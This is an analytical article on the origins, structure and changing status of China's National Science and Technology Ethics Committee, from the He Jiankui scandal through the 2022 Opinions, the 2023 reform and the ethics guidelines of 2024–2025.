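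Better evidence comes from before the meeting. According to Huang Jiefu, the leadership already favoured a national ethics committee in December 2018. In May 2019, *Reboot ethics governance in China* (Lei, Zhai and Qiu, 2019) reported that the science ministry and the National Health Commission had been reflecting on what the case showed about the regulation of research. The Reform Commission's record also suggests a change. Its research-integrity policy of March 2018 left out ethics review, but sixteen months later the commission put a national ethics committee at the top of its list.

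Neither the official summary nor China Daily's column of 31 July explaining the committee mentions the He Jiankui scandal. The column instead gave as reasons the growing part science and technology played in society and China's lack of a rigorous mechanism for evaluating their ethics. But the omission from the summary is weak evidence against a link between the scandal and the committee. Xinhua described all eleven documents in general terms and did not trace any of them to a particular incident. Leaders may also have preferred not to tie a new national institution to an embarrassment. China Daily discussed He by name in August, so state media were not avoiding the subject altogether.

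A more serious objection is that calls for a national body predate the scandal. Zhai said there had "long been calls" for a top-level committee, and the task force commissioned by the Chinese Academy of Sciences had proposed a national bioethics commission in 2017. But the leadership is not known to have acted on the idea before November 2018.

The scandal also does not explain why the committee covers all of science and technology. A body for medicine or the life sciences, which both Huang Jiefu and the 2017 task force had asked for, would have been enough to deal with gene-edited babies. The wider scope makes more sense as a response to the problems Zhai cited, the division of rules among ministries and the spread of other risky technologies. Most likely, the scandal persuaded the leadership to act on an old proposal, and officials broadened it while drafting the plan. Without the plan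 or any record of its drafting, this remains an inference.

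## The formal set-up, the ministry secretariat and the change of status in 2023

### When the committee began

The committee was most likely founded in October 2019, three months after the Reform Commission approved the founding plan. Peng and colleagues give that month, though they cite no official notice for it. Xue and Shang also date the committee to 2019. In a single article, Enkai Zhang dates it to 2020 in the history of the rules and to 2019 in the description of the current system.

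Caixin reported that the top state and Party bodies jointly announced the committee less than a year after the scandal, so before late November 2019. This seems to fit a separate notice that autumn, perhaps from the two general offices, better than the July meeting, because the Reform Commission is a Party body and the announcement was joint. The 2020 date may refer to the committee's first meeting or the start of its work, but it could equally be a mistake.

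The committee's powers seem to have been still unsettled after the July approval. Jia (2020), in *Research ethics*, records a discussion that Chinese scientists and ethicists held between the approval and the launch, though the journal did not publish it until October 2020. Duan Weiwen, a philosopher of technology at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, said that the membership was nearly complete but that officials were still discussing the committee's exact function and jurisdiction.

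Duan hoped the committee would take charge of evaluating the ethics of cutting-edge research, because ordinary local hospitals lacked the expertise. He also expected it to set norms for new fields, help punish wrongdoers and give early warning of problems. Zhai Xiaomei told the same meeting that riskier projects would soon need approval from a provincial, municipal or ministerial committee as well as the researcher's own institution.

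The legislature later gave the committee a basis in law. Enkai Zhang reports that the 2021 revision of the science and technology progress law incorporated the committee's work.

### Members and subcommittees

The 2022 Opinions assign duties to the committee's "member institutions", so ministries and other institutions belong to it. Neither the Opinions nor the earlier draft names those institutions or the committee's chair.

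The ten bodies that issued general ethics review rules in September 2023 may be the best guide to the committee's membership. They were the ministries for science, education, industry and agriculture, the National Health Commission, the national academies for science, social science and engineering, the China Association for Science and Technology, and the technology committee of the Central Military Commission. This is a guess, because the notice that lists them does not identify them as members of the committee.

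The committee has three subcommittees, for life sciences, medicine and artificial intelligence. Caixin's wording suggests that the committee set them up after it was founded. The 2022 Opinions name the same three fields when they require institutions doing sensitive research to have their own ethics committees.

Liao and colleagues think each subcommittee has too much to do, since a single group has to design policy and write guidelines for a whole area of science. They suggest setting up working groups for particular technologies to write the guidelines and revise them regularly. This would bring the committee closer to the 2017 proposal for a bioethics commission with specialised sub-commissions. Liao and colleagues also want provinces and cities to create regional committees faster. These would train and assess the committees at hospitals and universities.

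### The secretariat at the Ministry of Science and Technology

The ministry handles the secretariat's day-to-day work. This arrangement was already in a draft policy that one of the ministry's departments published for comment on 28 July 2021, and the 2022 Opinions kept it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has translated both texts into English, as *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2025) and *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2025). The committee had existed for well over a year when the draft appeared, so an earlier document may have placed the secretariat at the ministry.

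Neither text describes the secretariat's daily work. A secretariat would normally prepare meetings, circulate drafts and collect reports. The member institutions write ethical norms, oversee reviews and educate researchers in their own fields. For a hospital trial, the National Health Commission would write and enforce the rules, while the secretariat would be at the science ministry.

Housing the secretariat in the ministry creates a conflict of interest, because the ministry's main business is to promote research. Duan said in the published discussion that some Chinese policymakers still saw looser ethical requirements as a competitive advantage, and that policymakers did not want ethics problems to become scandals about how China manages its science. He was not talking about the secretariat, but a ministry with those attitudes would be a poor place for it. The 2017 task force would have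 avoided the problem by keeping its proposed commission outside the ministries.

On the other hand, the ministry has influence over research funding. The Opinions require ethics checks at every stage of publicly funded programmes, from the call for proposals to the final assessment, and allow funders to recover grants from violators. Researchers might find it easier to ignore an office with no influence over funding. The Opinions also treat promoting innovation and preventing risk as one task, which is probably the closest to an official answer to the objection.

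In May 2022, two months after the Opinions came out, Peng and colleagues wrote that many national agencies still had unclear authority and responsibilities, and that nobody could tell which of them was in charge of human germline editing. The Opinions make each ministry responsible for its own field. That works for a drug trial or a farm experiment, but germline editing falls within the fields of several ministries.

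### What changed between the 2021 draft and the 2022 Opinions

The draft described the committee as the "highest advisory, review, regulatory, and organizational coordination body" for ethics in science and technology. The two general offices removed this phrase from the final text, which Xinhua published on 20 March 2022. They changed several other points too:

| Subject | Draft, July 2021 | Opinions, March 2022 |
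|---|---|---|
| Rank of the committee | Highest body for advice, review, regulation and coordination | None given |
| General task | To guide, coordinate and promote the national system of ethics governance | The same |
| List of high-risk research | An idea to study, with no body in charge | The committee is to draw it up |
| Register of risky projects | A public register, as an idea to explore | Compulsory registration, with no mention of public access |
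| Ministries and local authorities | Must report regularly to the committee and accept supervision | The same |
| Research on people or laboratory animals | Needs approval from an ethics committee if the ethical risk is high | Needs approval under the existing rules, whatever the risk |
| Longest ban for violators | Permanent | "A certain period", for publicly funded work only |

The deleted phrase would have made the committee an adviser, a coordinator and a regulator, settling the question left open by the press reports of 2019. But the draft gave the committee no procedure for reviewing a project or inspecting a laboratory, and the next sentence left review and regulation to the member institutions. The general offices therefore removed a title more than a working power. The general offices gave no public explanation. They may have wanted to remove the contradiction, or the ministries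 may have objected to a regulator above them.

The revision did give the committee a definite job, the high-risk list. The committee also kept a form of supervision, though over ministries and local governments rather than scientists.

If a university laboratory with no attached hospital wanted to edit human embryos, the Opinions would require the university to have an ethics committee, because the work is in the life sciences, and that committee would have to approve the project. If embryo editing were on the high-risk list, the laboratory would also have to register the work, and experts convened by a ministry or local authority would check the university's decision. The national committee would have decided what went on the list and would later receive the ministry's report on how it had supervised such work, but it would not see the application.

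CSET's translators think the change of title from "Guiding Opinions" to "Opinions" reduced the document's authority. The weaker title matters less than it might, because the central offices of both the Party and the government issued the final text. The table also shows that the penalties became lighter but more research needed approval.

### The reform of March 2023

In March 2023 China reorganised its Party and state institutions. CSET's *Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions*, a translation of the official plan, describes a new Central Science and Technology Commission that decides and coordinates science policy for the Party's Central Committee. The plan also restructured the Ministry of Science and Technology, which took on the work of the commission's executive office. According to Enkai Zhang, the minister heads that office.

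One sentence of the plan made the ethics committee an "academic and professional expert committee" under the new commission's leadership and ended its status as a coordinating body of the State Council. CSET's translation describes the committee's old role as "decision-making and coordinating", which probably overstates the authority it lost, since the ministries had kept their own powers.

The plan did not mention the secretariat or specify whether ministries still had to report to the committee, as the 2022 Opinions had required. The science ministry probably kept the secretariat. If so, the ministry now served both the committee and the commission above it.

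A BioNews commentator who researches Chinese life-science policy takes the change to mean that the government believed the committee had "completed its mission". In this reading, the leadership created an administrative body to deal with the aftermath of the gene-edited babies and no longer needed it once the new laws and review rules were in place. The commentator also sees the change as the start of a new era in China's ethical governance.

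The timing gives this some support, since by then China had made implanting edited embryos a crime and revised its medical review rules. But the reform also created new Party bodies for finance and social work and abolished four leading groups in science and technology, along with their offices. The ethics committee may have lost its government role simply because the Party was taking over the coordination of science as a whole. If the leaders had thought the committee's work was finished, they could have abolished it along with the four leading groups.

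### Two sets of review rules, before and after

Two documents from 2023 show the change in practice. On 18 February, four government bodies issued new rules for medical and life-science research on people, translated as *Measures for Ethical Review of Life Science and Medical Research* (National Health Commission, 2023). According to the Chinese cover notice, the National Science and Technology Ethics Committee had deliberated on and passed the measures, and the State Council had agreed to their release. On 7 September, ten bodies issued trial rules for ethics review in all of science and technology. The notice for these rules recorded the agreement of the Central Science and Technology Commission and did not mention the committee.

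The committee formally passed national rules in February, one month before the reform, though the State Council also had to consent. The Party commission approved the next set in September, six months after the reform. Those rules covered far more ground and involved the military, so they might have needed a higher body's approval even without the reform.

The February measures closed several gaps that He Jiankui had exploited. They apply to universities and research institutes as well as hospitals. The researcher, the ethics committee and the institution must each enter their part of the record in a national database before the work starts, which makes it harder to pass off a forged approval. Researchers must also tell participants about alternative treatments in the consent form, which He Jiankui's team had failed to do.

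The measures give the national committee no task of its own. The National Health Commission supervises hospitals, the education ministry supervises universities, and the authority for traditional Chinese medicine supervises research in its field. According to Xue and Shang, an earlier draft required a higher ethics committee to review projects that raised serious ethical concerns. The final measures instead refer researchers whose work is on the high-risk list to separate national requirements.

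The September rules supplied a second review of this kind. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025) sets out the steps:

1. The institution's ethics committee decides whether the project is on a list of activities that need a second review, and carries out the first review itself.
2. If the project passes, the institution applies to the local authority or the ministry responsible for its field.
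3. That authority convenes at least five experts, including specialists in the research field and people trained in ethics and law. Nobody who sits on the institution's committee may take part.
4. The experts check whether the first decision was lawful and whether it assessed the risks reasonably.

This is close to the layered system that Zhai predicted in 2019. Duan had wanted the national committee to evaluate such projects, but the rules assign this to panels that ministries and local authorities assemble. The Ministry of Science and Technology publishes the list and can update it. The committee may well have helped write the list, as planned in the 2022 Opinions, but the relevant article mentions only the ministry.

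The general rules single out genetic engineering of human germ cells, invasive brain-computer interfaces, artificial intelligence models that can manipulate public opinion, and highly autonomous systems whose decisions could endanger lives. Qiu Renzong, another participant in the published discussion, had said that military hospitals and institutions needed better supervision. The scope of the rules also addresses this complaint, since the military's technology committee was one of the ten bodies that issued them.

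The two sets of rules still set different thresholds for approving a project. The February medical measures require the approval of more than half of an ethics committee's full membership, while the general rules from September require two-thirds of the members present. If all seven members of a committee attend, a study needs four votes under the medical rules and five under the general ones. The difference is small, but one might have expected a national coordinating body to remove it.

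### Guidelines from 2024 onwards

Since losing its government role, the committee has mainly written guidelines. Enkai Zhang lists three from 2024, on human genome editing, brain-computer interfaces and research that mixes human and animal cells. Zhang also lists one from 2025 on organoids, miniature organ-like tissues grown from human cells. The life sciences and medical subcommittees released all of these except the brain-computer interface guidelines, which may have come from the artificial intelligence subcommittee.

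The genome-editing guidelines are the most directly relevant to the committee's origins. They distinguish between editing body cells, which affects only the patient, and editing germ cells. According to BioNews, this was at least the fourth time in recent years that China had stated its ban on reproductive genome editing at national level. But the commentator finds the guidelines' tone clearly favourable to research. Their first principle is to advance human welfare and social prosperity, and they say researchers should balance precaution against the benefits of moving ahead.

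Zhai, a key author, said in an interview that the aim was to support genome research prudently and to "leave an opening" for future clinical research on germline editing. This is consistent with the position she and her colleagues took in *Nature* in 2019.

The BioNews commentator mainly objects that the guidelines direct scientists to do good without addressing who decides what is good. They provide for openness and data sharing, but give the public little part in deciding which research should go ahead. They also do not cover the stigma that new treatments might create for disabled people. The stigma that the couples in He Jiankui's trial faced shows why this matters. The guidelines require specialised ethics training for researchers, though the commentator points out that they leave its content and the trainers' qualifications unclear.

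Scholars disagree about how much force such documents have. Enkai Zhang argues that Chinese ethics oversight lacks "hard constraint" and relies mainly on self-discipline, partly because the national committee is only an expert body. Sawai, Ishida and colleagues (2026), in *What counts as an embryo?*, report that researchers regard the organoid guidelines as binding despite their name. Both claims can be true. A scientist who depends on state grants has good reason to obey a guideline even if it carries no penalty of its own. A scientist like He Jiankui, who had private money and was willing to deceive, has much less reason to obey.

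Sawai and colleagues also attribute the organoid guidelines to the Ministry of Science and Technology, while Enkai Zhang attributes them to the committee. The shared secretariat is a likely reason for the confusion. If ministry staff prepare and publish the committee's documents, outsiders will find it hard to tell whose they are.

The committee is less visible in artificial intelligence (AI) policy. The science ministry already had a separate expert committee on AI governance, which published its principles in June 2019, a month before the Reform Commission approved the founding plan. In July 2026 an action plan on international AI ethics was released at a conference in Shanghai under the guidance of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and "relevant parties". Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) says the industry ministry will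 carry the plan forward with international organisations, and does not mention the committee. The committee could be among the unnamed parties, but there is no public sign that it led the work.

The committee is separate from the China Society for Science and Technology Ethics, an academic association that the 2022 Opinions had called for to support research on the subject. Xinhua's *China establishes national sci-tech ethics society to promote responsible innovation* (2026) reports that the society was founded at Fudan University in Shanghai on 27 November 2026, with the scientist Mei Hong as its first president. The society will work on ethical standards, give professional advice and run training, so its activities will overlap with the committee's.
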